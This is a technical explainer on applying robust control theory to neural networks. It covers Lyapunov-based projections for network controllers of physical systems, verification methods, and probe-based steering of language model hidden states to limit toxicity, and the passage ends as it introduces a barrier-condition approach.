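# Robust control of neural network outputs and the evidence that it makes them more reliable

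## What robust control means when the system is a neural network

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs feedback to keep a system meeting its performance criteria when the engineer's model of it is partly wrong or outside disturbances push it off course, as long as the errors and disturbances stay within a stated range. Engineers developed it from the late 1970s onwards for aircraft, chemical plants and other machines. Since about 2020, researchers have applied it, along with looser forms of feedback control, to neural networks that drive machines or generate text, images or robot actions. They hope that a controller running alongside a network can keep its output within limits that training alone does not ensure.

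### Feedback in a car

A car's cruise control has most of the parts that control theory describes. The car is the plant, the system being controlled. A sensor measures its speed. The controller is a rule that computes a correction from this measurement. It compares the speed with the driver's chosen speed, called the setpoint, and opens or closes the throttle, which is the actuator. A hill is a disturbance because it makes the car's speed differ from the predicted speed. If the designer assumed an empty car, a loaded trailer makes the model wrong, and control engineers can treat that error as another disturbance. The performance criterion is a measurable definition of success, such as keeping the speed within one metre per second of the setpoint.

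This is a closed loop, because the throttle setting depends on the current speed. An open-loop controller would set the throttle in advance from a map of the road and a model of the engine, and it would not correct for errors in either. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) simulated a car speeding up from 25 to 30 metres per second, with its mass varied from 1,000 to 3,000 kilograms. The same controller brought every version of the car to the new speed within about five seconds, using the speed error and no measurement of the mass.

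Feedback can also make a stable system unstable, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, and it carries the sensor's errors into the plant. Those errors matter a good deal for neural networks, where the sensor is usually a statistical estimate.

### Why optimal control was not enough

From the late 1950s, computers made it practical to calculate a controller instead of tuning it by hand. The best-known result is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which takes a linear model of the plant and finds the feedback rule that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. Where engineers cannot measure every variable, they add a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing variables from noisy measurements. The combination is called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, say LQG became popular because its design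 procedure is automated and it shows the limits of achievable performance. They also mention its use in the space programme and in aircraft design, where good models were often available.

LQR tolerates a good deal of model error. The course notes *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* state that, for any linear system and any weights that meet the standard conditions, the loop stays stable if the actuator's true strength is anything from half the assumed value upwards, or if the response lags by up to 60 degrees (a sixth of a cycle). Engineers call these allowances the gain margin and the phase margin. Whether LQG control had any such guaranteed margins was an open question until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has none.

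The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one measured output. The designer assumes that the actuator has a strength of 1, while its true strength is m. Two settings shape the design: the weight q on errors, and the intensity σ of the disturbance that the filter allows for. The loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

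So m must stay below 1 + 1/(d·f). When q and σ are both 60, d and f are both 10, and an actuator 1 per cent stronger than assumed destabilises the loop. Raising q and σ further shrinks the margin towards zero, although the controller is always optimal for its model. Doyle remarked that control engineers had often treated such settings as a rough way to make a design less sensitive to error.

Doyle's counterexample showed that optimality for a model does not, in general, guarantee anything about plants that differ slightly from the model. It also showed that a guarantee can disappear when the controller has to work from an estimate of the plant's state instead of the state itself, as a controller attached to a neural network usually must. The counterexample did not show that most LQG designs are fragile, and the method stayed in wide use, but Doyle concluded that designers had to test the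 margins of each design separately. Over the following decade, robust control developed as a more systematic answer that included model error in the design problem from the start.

### The small-gain theorem and the H-infinity norm

Much of the theory rests on one quantity. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal passing through it, taken over all possible signals:

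γ = sup ‖y‖ / ‖u‖,

where u is the input, y the output, and ‖·‖ a measure of a signal's overall size, such as the square root of its total energy.

The small-gain theorem applies to two systems connected in a loop, so that each feeds the other. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) gives a version in which the loop has a finite gain if each system has a finite gain and the product of the two gains is less than one. The theorem holds for nonlinear systems and needs only rough information about the parts, which makes it useful when part of a plant is unknown. An engineer can model the unknown part as a separate block and describe it only by an upper bound on its gain.

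Take a block with a gain of 2 and a feedback path with a gain of 0.4. The product is 0.8, so the loop is stable. A disturbance of size 1 leaves the block at size 2 at most, comes back through the feedback path at 0.8, leaves the block again at 1.6, comes back at 0.64, and so on. Every round trip shrinks the signal by at least a fifth, and the contributions add up to a finite total. Åström and Murray give the formula for the gain of the closed loop, which here works out as

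γ₁ / (1 − γ₁γ₂) = 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10.

If the engineer has underestimated the block's gain and the true value is 2.4, the product is 0.96 and the bound rises from 10 to 60. At a true gain of 2.5, the product is 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees stability. The loop may still be stable, because the theorem ignores the timing of signals and allows for the case in which they always reinforce each other. Åström and Murray warn that the theorem can be very conservative for this reason.

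For a linear system, the gain measured by energy is the H-infinity norm:

‖G‖∞ = sup |G(iω)|, taken over all frequencies ω.

The H-infinity norm is the most a system can magnify a disturbance. If the norm equals 3, no disturbance of any shape can come out more than three times as large as it went in. One can find the norm by feeding the system a sine wave at each frequency, recording how much the system magnifies each wave, and taking the largest figure. With several inputs and outputs, one takes the largest magnification in any direction. H-infinity design searches for a controller that makes the norm small. The textbook *Control Theory Tutorial* explains that a loop with a lower maximum gain tolerates larger model errors and responds less to disturbances and noise.

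Deciding which errors to allow for is hard. Engineers call the stated range of disturbances and model errors the uncertainty set. If the set is too small, the real plant may lie outside it, and if it is too large, there may be no controller that works for all of it. A controller designed on a model may also fail on the plant even when the two behave almost identically without feedback. Åström and Murray compare two systems whose responses are almost indistinguishable without feedback, but when the same feedback is applied to each, one settles and the other becomes unstable.

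### The strict sense of "robust"

A method is robust control in the strict sense if it specifies an uncertainty set and a performance criterion, and guarantees that the criterion holds over the whole set. The loop worked out above qualifies if the engineer defines the set as every block with a gain of at most 2.4, and the criterion as an output never more than 60 times the size of the disturbance. If the set extends to a gain of 2.5, the small-gain theorem no longer provides a guarantee.

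In the machine-learning literature, "robust" often means only that a method worked in many tests, which is a weaker claim. The cruise control illustrates the difference, because Åström and Murray examined the same controller in both ways. They designed it for a car of 1,600 kilograms in fourth gear at 25 metres per second. They then simulated the car on a 3-degree slope with masses up to 2,000 kilograms, in third to fifth gear, at speeds from 10 to 40 metres per second. The largest speed error was between 0.2 and 0.6 metres per second, and the car recovered in about 15 seconds. This sweep of cases is encouraging, but an engineer cannot learn from it how the controller would handle effects that the simulation left out, such as delays in the engine's electronics.

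Åström and Murray also calculated that the same controller keeps the loop stable for any model error that is itself stable and, at every frequency, smaller than 87 per cent of the model's response. This bound covers infinitely many cars, including some with faults that nobody thought to simulate. But it guarantees only stability, which is less useful to know than the speed error that the sweep measured and that a driver would notice.

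Three other terms from control engineering recur in work on neural networks. Optimal control, of which LQR is the standard example, minimises a stated cost for a stated model. PID control adds up three terms, proportional to the current error e, to its accumulated sum and to its rate of change:

u = k_p·e + k_i·∫e dt + k_d·de/dt.

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control is by far the most common kind of feedback. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical works and paper mills, 97 per cent of which used it. If the loop settles, the integral term removes any lasting error, even in a nonlinear plant. Model predictive control uses a model to predict the system's behaviour some steps ahead and picks the sequence of inputs that minimises an objective function within the constraints. It applies only the first input, then repeats the calculation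 from a new measurement.

None of these methods requires an uncertainty set. Engineers can add one and prove that a property holds across it, and LQR with full measurement does guarantee stability over a range of actuator strengths. Without an uncertainty set and a proof over it, a PID or predictive controller may be very good feedback control, but it does not pass the three-part test.

### How a network becomes a plant

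To treat something as a plant, an engineer needs a state that changes step by step, something to measure and something to adjust. A neural network offers all of these. It passes its input through a series of layers, each of which applies a fixed kind of calculation with its own adjustable numbers, the weights. After each layer the network holds a vector of numbers, its hidden state. In a residual network, a design whose main idea current language models share, each layer adds a correction to the hidden state that it receives:

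z(k+1) = z(k) + w(k)·Σ(W(k)·z(k)),

where z(k) is the hidden state at layer k, w(k) and W(k) are weights, and Σ is a fixed nonlinear function. As Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, explain, computers approximate the solution of a differential equation in the same way, one small step after another, so the layer number can play the part of time. They treat the weights as the control input, which turns training into a problem of open-loop control design. Training fixes the weights in advance, and they do not change in response to what happens in a particular run.

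In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) focus mainly on how to control a network after its weights are frozen. The control input is then a correction that a controller computes from the network's present state. They take this approach because, they argue, safety requirements depend on the user, the task and the surroundings at the time of use, and no training procedure can list all of these beforehand. They grant that weight updates are also a form of feedback, but a very slow one. Their argument supports using a controller that acts while the network runs, but whether a given controller works has to be tested unless there is a proof.

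A language model adds further loops around the layers. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network runs the text so far through all its layers and turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Amo Alonso and Pavone separate four axes along which the state of such a system changes, and illustrate them with a user who asks a model to book a flight to Boston. The token axis lies inside a single layer, where the network mixes information between positions in the text. For example, the fragment "noon" draws almost entirely on the preceding fragment, "after". The depth axis runs from layer to layer. At layer 8 the choice of the next token is still vague, and by layer 24 the network has nearly settled on "noon". Along the generation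 axis, the network produces the reply one token at a time, in eleven complete passes. A diffusion image generator also takes repeated steps along this axis, but each step refines a complete noisy image instead of appending to it. The interaction axis runs from exchange to exchange. The user answers that a morning flight would suit, with a window seat, and this answer becomes part of the next input. The axes are nested, so one step along the interaction axis requires a complete reply, and each token of that reply requires a complete pass through the layers.

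Controllers that act while the network is running operate mainly on the depth, generation and interaction axes. The parts of the cruise control have the following counterparts in these controllers.

| Axis | State | Sensor | Actuator | Main disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Hidden state at a layer | Probe: a small function, often linear, that reads a property such as sentiment from the hidden state | Steering: a change to the hidden state while the network runs | New prompts and tokens, which alter the starting state; errors in the probe |
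| Generation | Text or image so far | Score of the unfinished output, for example for toxicity | Change to the rule that picks the next token or refines the image | Random draws in the generation rule |
| Interaction | Conversation or task record so far | Score of a finished reply or action | A further prompt, example or instruction | Responses of users, software or the physical world |

The axes differ in how much of the system a controller can access. On the depth axis, it can read the hidden state and change it directly. On the interaction axis, it can observe only the finished output, and there is no model of how the world will respond. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider the interaction axis the hardest to govern and would use control there as a last line of defence.

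The loops also disturb one another. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that "a slow loop's reference is a fast loop's disturbance." For example, a new instruction in the conversation changes the conditions under which any controller inside the network has to work. Researchers designed and evaluated all the controllers that the article covers on one axis at a time, so a guarantee for one controller may not hold in a system that runs several.

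The three-part test is therefore hard for a generative model to meet. On the interaction axis, the uncertainty set would have to describe what users may type and what other software may send back. On the depth axis, the layers are so high-dimensional and nonlinear that, according to Amo Alonso and Pavone, their behaviour can rarely be predicted or certified by inspection alone. The small-gain theorem applies to nonlinear systems, but applying it requires establishing that the network has a finite gain and that the product of the gains around the loop is below one.

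### Hard constraints, soft constraints and reliability

A controlled system never violates a hard constraint, provided the stated assumptions hold, and violates a soft constraint less often than it would without the controller. This distinction is sharper for language models than for cars because language models draw tokens at random. The usual formula for turning hidden states into probabilities gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so a controller that only makes an unwanted word less likely imposes a soft constraint, however strong the effect. To impose a hard constraint, the controller has to remove the word from the draw, and even then the model may output the same idea in other words.

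Reliability is the rate at which real outputs meet the performance criterion. Suppose the criterion is "no insult to the user" and readers find an insult in 20 of 1,000 replies. Reliability is then 98 per cent for prompts of that kind. A controller usually regulates a different quantity. On the depth axis, for example, it might keep the reading of a sentiment probe inside a chosen band at a given layer. If the probe is linear, a simple formula gives the exact correction, so the controller can enforce the band as a hard constraint, with no exceptions. The text can still be hostile, because later layers may undo the correction or the probe may respond to something that merely accompanies hostile language in the examples researchers used to fit it.

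Amo Alonso and Pavone contrast certificates, which are proofs or computed bounds with stated conditions, with benchmark scores, which measure typical behaviour on a fixed set of tests that developers can overfit or game. Certificates do have the advantage that users can see from the conditions when they may fail. But a certificate for a probe reading applies to the text only as far as the reading and the text agree. Measuring that agreement requires running the model on prompts like those it will get in use and checking what it writes.

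## Proofs for networks that drive physical systems

Robust control applies most directly to neural networks when the network controls a machine. A network might read the position and speed of a drone and send commands to its rotors. Engineers know the drone's equations of motion to within errors they can bound, and they can write the performance criterion as an inequality in quantities such as height or angle. Researchers have two main ways to prove that the system satisfies this inequality. They can build it into the controller as a constraint, so that it holds whatever the network's weights are, or train the network first and verify it afterwards.

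Many of these proofs rely on a Lyapunov function. This is a function V that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, much like the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest. If V keeps falling at a minimum rate under every allowed disturbance, the plant must approach the target. Nobody has to predict a particular trajectory, because it is enough to check how V changes at each state. A common requirement is

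dV/dt ≤ −α·V,

which makes V shrink at least as fast as e^(−αt).

### A worked case

Take a plant with a single state x, a control action u and a disturbance w:

dx/dt = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ |x|/2.

Without control, x grows. Let V be x², and require it to decay at rate α = 1. Since dV/dt = 2x(x + u + w), the requirement is

2x(x + u + w) ≤ −x².

For positive x, the worst disturbance is w = x/2, and the inequality reduces to u ≤ −2x. At x = 2, the action must be −4 or lower. The controller can pass on a network output of −5 unchanged, but it moves an output of −3 to −4, the nearest action that meets the requirement.

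The correction matters because an action of −3 would leave x at 2 whenever the disturbance took its largest value, 1. With −4, x falls at a rate of at least 1, so V falls at a rate of at least 4, which is the rate required when V = 4. The guarantee covers only disturbances in the uncertainty set. If the disturbance were 2, as large as the state instead of half its size, x would stay at 2 even with the corrected action.

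### Building the constraint into the controller

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, applied this correction to plants with several states and actions. Their main model is

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖,

where the engineer knows the matrices A, B, G, C and D. The disturbance w can be anything within the bound, so it can stand for gusts of wind as well as for nonlinear effects that the linear terms leave out.

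Before training, the method solves a convex optimisation problem, which standard software handles reliably. The solution gives a linear controller u = Kx and a matrix P such that V = xᵀPx falls at the required rate under every allowed disturbance. At each moment of operation, the network outputs an action û. The method then computes the set of actions that would make V fall fast enough from the current state and applies the one nearest to û, an operation called projection. The set is never empty because it always contains the linear controller's action, Kx. The resulting controller has the linear controller's stability guarantee but can take any other action compatible with it.

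When the bound on the disturbance does not depend on the action (D = 0), the projection is a short formula:

u = û − max(0, (ηᵀû − ζ)/(ηᵀη))·η.

Here η = 2BᵀPx measures how strongly each component of the action changes V, and ηᵀu may not exceed the limit ζ, which accounts for the worst disturbance. In the scalar case at x = 2, η is 4 and ζ is −16. A proposed action of −3 gives ηᵀu = −12, which is 4 above the limit, so the formula subtracts (4/16)·4 = 1 and returns −4.

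Training algorithms can differentiate through this formula, so the network learns with the correction in place. The guarantee does not depend on the weights, so the network can also experiment safely during training. In the tests, the projected networks stayed stable throughout training, while the unprojected ones became unstable early on when an adversary chose the disturbances.

Donti and colleagues simulated five main systems: two synthetic ones with random matrices, a cart balancing a pole, a drone moving in a vertical plane, and a small electricity grid with solar panels and storage. They measured the objective that LQR minimises, averaged over 50 runs, under ordinary disturbances and again under adversarial ones. The adversary optimised the disturbance against each controller every 10 steps, looking 40 steps ahead and staying within the bound. The table gives the ordinary result first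 and the adversarial result second, and lower is better. The networks in the table learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| System | Robust linear controller | Network alone | Network with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, D = 0 | 253 / 1,009 | 21 / unstable | 33 / 2,321 |
| Synthetic, D ≠ 0 | 199 / 1,900 | 82 / unstable | 80 / 1,669 |
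| Cart and pole | 10.2 / 42.2 | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Planar drone | 13.8 / 64.8 | 7.7 / 137.6 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Small grid | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / unstable | 0.61 / 8.91 |

The projected network never became unstable, and under ordinary disturbances its cost was always lower than the robust linear controller's. Projection added little to the cost in these cases, but it added much more for networks trained with a planner that knew the true dynamics. On the drone, projection raised such a network's cost under ordinary disturbances from 2.5 to 11.0.

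The proof guarantees only that V decays, and doesn't limit the control cost. In the grid experiments, the projected network and the linear controller both remained stable under adversarial disturbances, but the network's control cost was nine times as high. An operator who cares mainly about worst-case voltage and frequency would do better with the linear controller.

The closed-form projection adds little computing time. Running 50 drone episodes in parallel took 1.30 seconds with the projection and 1.19 seconds without it, while a robust version of model predictive control took about 56 minutes. When the disturbance bound depends on the action, the projection needs an iterative solver, and the time for the cart and pole rose from 0.84 to 13.4 seconds.

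The weakest step is the choice of disturbance bounds. For the cart and the drone, w mainly represents the gap between the true equations and a linear approximation. Donti and colleagues fitted the bound on this gap using a grid of points, with 50 values for each variable, and they acknowledge that the bounds may be slightly inexact. The proof also assumes that the action changes continuously, but the simulated controllers updated it only every 0.01 to 0.05 seconds. The set of permitted actions also doesn't include any limit on the actuator's strength. In the scalar case, a state of 100 would call for an action of −200, which a real motor might be unable to deliver.

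### Replacing activation functions with inequalities

Engineers who do not want to alter a trained network can verify it instead. This tends to give weaker results, and *Rational Neural Network Controllers* (2023) warns that robustness guarantees calculated for a finished controller can be poor. The main difficulty is the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit of a network applies to its input. The classical tools of control theory work best on linear systems, and a network may contain thousands of these nonlinear steps.

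One solution is to replace each nonlinear part with an inequality. The function tanh, a common activation, always returns a value q between zero and its input p, so

q·(p − q) ≥ 0.

More generally, if q lies between αp and βp, then (q − αp)(βp − q) ≥ 0. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is an inequality of this kind, quadratic in the signals and added up over time. The gain bound in the small-gain theorem is a simple example. The engineer removes the nonlinear part from the model and lets q be any signal that satisfies the constraint. Anything that holds for all such signals also holds for the original system.

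This step makes the analysis less precise. For an input of 2, tanh returns 0.96, but the constraint permits anything from 0 to 2. The analysis therefore has to cover many networks besides the actual one, and it may produce a bound too wide to be useful, or no bound at all.

To obtain a certificate, a computer searches for a function V that is never negative, a weight λ ≥ 0 and the smallest number γ such that

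dV/dt + λ·(constraint) ≤ |η|² − |z|²/γ²,

where η now stands for the signals entering the system and z for the error of interest. Adding this up over time, with V starting at zero, gives

total of |z|² ≤ γ² · total of |η|²,

because neither V nor the accumulated constraint can be negative. The number γ is therefore a gain from the inputs to the error, and it holds for every uncertainty that the constraints describe.

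*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) uses this method to bound how far a network-controlled machine's output can differ from that of a trusted design. The Keep-Close approach compares two closed loops that start from the same state. One has the uncertain plant and the trained network, and the other has a linear reference model and a conventional controller. The error z is the difference between their outputs.

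The two controllers can issue different commands because the network has learned the reference controller's rule imperfectly, or because it is responding to a state that has drifted away from the reference. Keep-Close uses the slope of the network's output between the two states to bound the effect of drift. It splits the learning error into a linear part, which it calculates, and a remainder, which it bounds with an IQC.

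The simpler test was a robot arm half a metre long, with two states (angle and angular speed) and a network with one hidden layer of 13 units. Gravity makes the arm nonlinear, and an IQC covers the difference between the angle and its sine for angles up to 90 degrees. The analysis gave γ = 0.040, which means that the size of the deviation is at most 4 per cent of the combined size of the reference signal and the reference angle. Size here is the square root of the total squared value over time.

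The larger test was a lander descending through the atmosphere of Mars, with six states and a network with three hidden layers of 40 units each. The bounds were 9.9, 19.9 and 15.8 per cent for the three position coordinates and between 1.2 and 2.4 per cent for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings starting more than 8 kilometres away along one horizontal axis and about 4 kilometres away along the other, the final error ranged from −170 to 70 metres on the first axis and from −460 to 90 metres on the second, which also had the larger bound.

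γ limits the total deviation over time, not its size at each instant. An error of one radian that lasted a thousandth of a second would have a total size of about 0.03, within a limit of 0.04. Zenati and Aouf prove a separate theorem about the largest instantaneous error, but their results for the arm and the lander are values of γ. They use these values to draw a band around the reference at every moment, although the output is not guaranteed to stay within it.

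The certificate also does not guarantee a safe landing. The usual guidance law for the lander is too nonlinear to serve as the reference, so they fitted a linear approximation, and the bounds measure closeness to that approximation. They report that both of the descents they show in detail stayed within the expected region, yet they label one a failed landing. A position error of up to a fifth of the reference signal may satisfy the certificate and still be too large for a safe touchdown.

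### Propagating bounds through the layers

Another family of verifiers works through the network layer by layer. The engineer specifies a box of possible inputs, with a lowest and highest value for each. For every unit, the verifier finds two straight lines that enclose the activation function over the range its input can take. Combining these lines across layers gives linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output over the whole box. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the box into smaller ones and computes bounds for each, a procedure called branch and bound.

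Suppose the task is to prove that max(0, x) − x/2 never falls below −0.1 for x between −1 and 1. The verifier can use zero as the lower line for max(0, x), but this only guarantees that the expression is at least −0.5, the value the line gives at x = 1, so the proof fails. If the verifier splits the range at x = 0, max(0, x) is exactly 0 on the left and exactly x on the right. The expression becomes −x/2 on the left and x/2 on the right. Neither is negative in its own half, so the proof succeeds.

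The verifier α,β-CROWN does this on graphics processors, which can handle many boxes at once. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, used it to certify network controllers together with their Lyapunov functions. For every state in a chosen box, α,β-CROWN has to show that one of two conditions holds:

- V is at least some threshold ρ, so the state lies outside the region that the certificate covers.
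- V will fall by at least a fixed fraction at the next step, and the next state will still be in the box.

The states in the box where V is below ρ then form a certified region of attraction, which means the plant returns to the target from any starting point in that region.

Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, including places from which the controller could not bring the plant back. This requirement made verification impossible on a planar drone, because a search for counterexamples kept finding violations during training. Under the new condition, Yang and colleagues could search for violating states during training with a gradient-based method that took little compute, add those states to the training data, and run the full verifier only after training.

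The full proof took 33 seconds for a pendulum with two states and 1.1 hours for a drone with six. The researchers also certified controllers that cannot observe the full state and rely on a second network, called an observer, to estimate it. One kept a pendulum upright using only readings of its angle and a motor limited to a third of the largest torque that gravity can exert. Another held a drone at constant height using six lidar beams, which measure distance. The proof for this drone took 8.9 hours and had to cover eight dimensions, which included the estimation errors as well as the states.

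Doyle's 1978 counterexample also combined a controller with an estimator, so a joint proof for the two is a real advance. It does not rule out the failure Doyle found, because the certificates of Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the starting state but not in the plant's equations. The required fall in V leaves room for some model error, but the certificates include no figure for how much.

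Errors in the verification software are another risk. Yang and colleagues found that the published code for an earlier method had skipped parts of the region it was meant to check in a six-dimensional model of an aircraft that takes off vertically. When they corrected the code, the method could no longer certify that system.

### Robust tubes and linearization error

Lyapunov certificates describe a return to a fixed target. A robot crossing a room full of obstacles needs a guarantee about its path, and a common one is a robust tube. The controller plans a nominal trajectory and calculates, for each future step, a set that contains every state the disturbances could produce. If the set extends 20 centimetres to either side, the planned path must stay at least 20 centimetres from any obstacle.

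Tubes are easy to calculate for linear plants, so planners usually replace the true equations with a linear approximation around the nominal trajectory. Near x = 1, for example, the line 2x − 1 approximates x² with an error of (x − 1)², which is at most 0.01 within a distance of 0.1 but reaches 1 at a distance of 1. If the plant stays within 0.1 of its nominal trajectory, an error bound that covers the wider range is a hundred times larger than necessary. Many planners ignore the error to run faster, so their tubes are no longer guaranteed to contain the true state.

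Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, calculate a local bound on the linearization error quickly enough to use while the machine is moving. For plants with known equations, they bound the curvature of the equations near the nominal path. For plants whose model is itself a neural network, they use the straight-line bounds of CROWN, the method on which α,β-CROWN builds. A wider tube allows larger errors, which in turn widen the tube, so the program alternates between planning the path, bounding the error and adjusting the feedback.

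For a satellite with seven states, including the error made the tubes only 4 per cent wider than leaving it out, and all 84 simulated runs stayed inside. Each iteration took 15 milliseconds, a rate of about 67 per second. The largest system, 14 simulated drones joined by spring-like forces, had 168 states, and all 100 runs that Fang and colleagues plotted for it stayed within the tubes. A version with eight drones and 96 states took 88 milliseconds per iteration, nearly six times as long as the satellite.

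Fang and colleagues used a neural network in only one experiment, to model the system being controlled and not as the controller. The network used five states to predict how a T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it. Accounting for linearization error roughly doubled the width of the tubes, but the wider tubes contained every simulated run of the learned model, while some runs left the narrower ones. They note that their bounds do not cover learning error, the difference between the network's predictions and the block's actual movement. The proof therefore applies to the learned model, although the block also reached its goal in a separate physics simulation.

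### What the proofs assume, and why text is harder

All of these results come from simulation, and their assumptions differ in strength. Donti and colleagues allow any disturbance within a stated bound, Zenati and Aouf require the plant's nonlinear parts to satisfy the chosen inequalities, and Yang and colleagues need exact equations. An engineer with access to the machine can check such assumptions by measuring its mass, motors and response to a push.

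Because a language model is software, its weights and the equations linking one hidden state to the next are known exactly, with no mass or friction to estimate. This makes some certificates easier to obtain for a single step inside the network than for a physical system.

High dimension is a serious obstacle to extending these proofs to larger systems. Yang and colleagues needed almost nine hours for eight dimensions and name dimension as the main limit on their approach. Halving a box once in every direction produces 256 pieces in eight dimensions and about 4 × 10⁵⁰ in 168. Verifiers avoid many of these cuts, and the 168-state result shows that methods that follow one path can handle many more dimensions than those that certify a whole region. But the drones in that result obeyed short, known equations, and each drone's motion depended mostly on its own 12 states. Even the smallest version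 of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, holds 768 numbers per token at each layer, and the layers mix them thoroughly.

The other obstacle, which unlimited computing power would not remove, is that the proofs above need an inequality in the plant's state that defines success, such as a height within a range or a distance from an object. They also need a meaningful way to measure how small a disturbance is. In the model of Donti and colleagues, the permitted disturbance shrinks to zero as the plant approaches its target. A conversation has no comparable resting point, and a user's next message can change its subject completely.

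Nobody has written an inequality over tokens or hidden states that separates insulting text from polite text, so researchers who want to prove something about text usually use a classifier or a probe instead.

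## Proofs about text generation and what they assume

Once a probe or classifier measures a property of text as a number, engineers can try to prove that a controller keeps that number within a limit. Three groups published such proofs for language models between 2024 and 2026. The proofs differ in how much of the model's internal computation they cover, and each needs further assumptions before it applies to the generated text.

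### Correcting the hidden state at each layer

*Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) introduced a method called Linear Semantic Control, or LiSeCo. It uses a linear probe for each layer, trained on texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. While the model is writing, each probe scores the hidden state at its layer. If the score is within the limit, the controller leaves the hidden state unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the score back to the limit.

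The size of this change follows from simple geometry. A linear probe multiplies each component of the hidden state z by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the reading W·z. Any change to z has one part parallel to W and another at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes the change longer without affecting the reading, so the smallest change must be a multiple of W. Adding c·W to the hidden state raises the reading by c‖W‖². Setting the new reading equal to the limit gives

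change = ((limit − W·z) / ‖W‖²)·W.

Suppose W = (3, 4), z = (1, 1) and the upper limit is 2. The reading is 7, which is 5 too high, and ‖W‖² is 25. The change is −5/25 times W, or (−0.6, −0.8). The new hidden state is (0.4, 0.2), and its reading is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. This change has length 1, whereas lowering only the first component would take a change of length 1.67.

For toxicity, Cheng and colleagues state the limit as a probability p. The probe converts a reading r into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−r)), so p = 0.1 means a reading of at most −2.2, and p = 0.01 means a reading of at most −4.6. A journal version from 2026 adds a lower limit, so the controller can keep a reading within a range.

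Donti and colleagues used the same projection to correct the commands of a network that controls a machine. Their inequality came from a Lyapunov function, so satisfying it at one moment also affected where the machine went next. LiSeCo's inequality applies only to the current reading. Cheng and colleagues first sought to minimise the total correction over all layers, accounting for how each layer transforms the hidden state. Solving that problem would have meant working backwards through the layers during generation, with no assurance of finding the best answer, so they solved it for each layer separately. The corrections may add up to more than necessary, but every reading still ends up within its limit.

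LiSeCo passes the three-part test for robust control if the performance criterion is the probe reading. The uncertainty set is then every hidden state that any prompt can produce, because the formula uses the measured state rather than a predicted one. The test is easy to pass here because the controller directly overwrites the quantity that the criterion refers to. The theorem proves only that the probe assigns the corrected hidden state a probability of at most p, which is a narrower claim than Cheng and colleagues' description of the intervention as guaranteed "in probability" to steer the output into the allowed region.

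### What LiSeCo did to the text

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, which each have roughly 7 to 8 billion weights. They trained and validated the probes on 30,000 comments with human labels. The probes classified between 86 and 90 per cent of the validation comments correctly, averaged over the layers. Each model then generated up to 50 tokens to continue each of 300 passages from the web, half of which had toxic continuations in the original data. The researchers used a separate classifier, trained on Twitter posts, to assess whether the results were toxic.

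The probe scores stayed below p, as the formula implies. Lowering p also reduced the share of texts that the outside classifier labelled toxic. On Llama, p = 0.01 did about as well as instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of following instructions. But this comparison used only 25 prompts to which the uncontrolled Llama had given a toxic continuation, so one text changes the toxic share by four percentage points.

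If the probes had captured toxicity correctly, the share of toxic texts should not have exceeded p, but it stayed within that limit only for Mistral. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the method works better when the probes agree with the outside classifier, so they measured the rank correlation between the two scores. It was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia, the last of which was not statistically significant. On Pythia, then, the controller was limiting a probe score that had little relation to the classifier's toxicity score.

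Cheng and colleagues also rated how natural the texts were, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each one. LiSeCo's texts remained fairly natural, though less so as the limit became stricter. A rival method, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states whatever their current reading, often repeated the same fragment over and over. Perplexity, an automatic measure of how hard a text is to predict, did not reveal this problem because repeated fragments are easy to predict.

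LiSeCo could also make text incoherent. In one example from 2024, with p = 0.01, Mistral wrote a few garbled words followed by a row of quotation marks. Such a text contains no insult, so it would count as a success if toxicity were the only measure. The controller also added 8 to 17 per cent to the time needed to generate each token.

The 2026 version adds two tasks, making text less negative and switching it from English to Spanish. Stricter limits on negativity gradually made the text less negative, and texts that were already acceptable changed little. In the Spanish task, the result depended heavily on which layers the controller corrected. When it corrected only the last layer of Llama, an external classifier gave the text an average probability of 0.40 of being Spanish. Correcting roughly the last two-thirds of the layers raised this to 0.99. The formula enforces the limit at every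 layer it is applied to, so a missed limit cannot explain the weak result for the last layer. Correcting all the layers also gave 0.99 but almost doubled the perplexity, from 11.0 to 21.5.

### The barrier condition

LiSeCo's theorem covers each layer separately. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) model the passage through all the layers as continuous motion, with depth as time. They aim to keep the toxicity score of the last token's hidden state below a threshold γ at every depth. They focus on the last token because the model uses that token's final hidden state to predict the next word.

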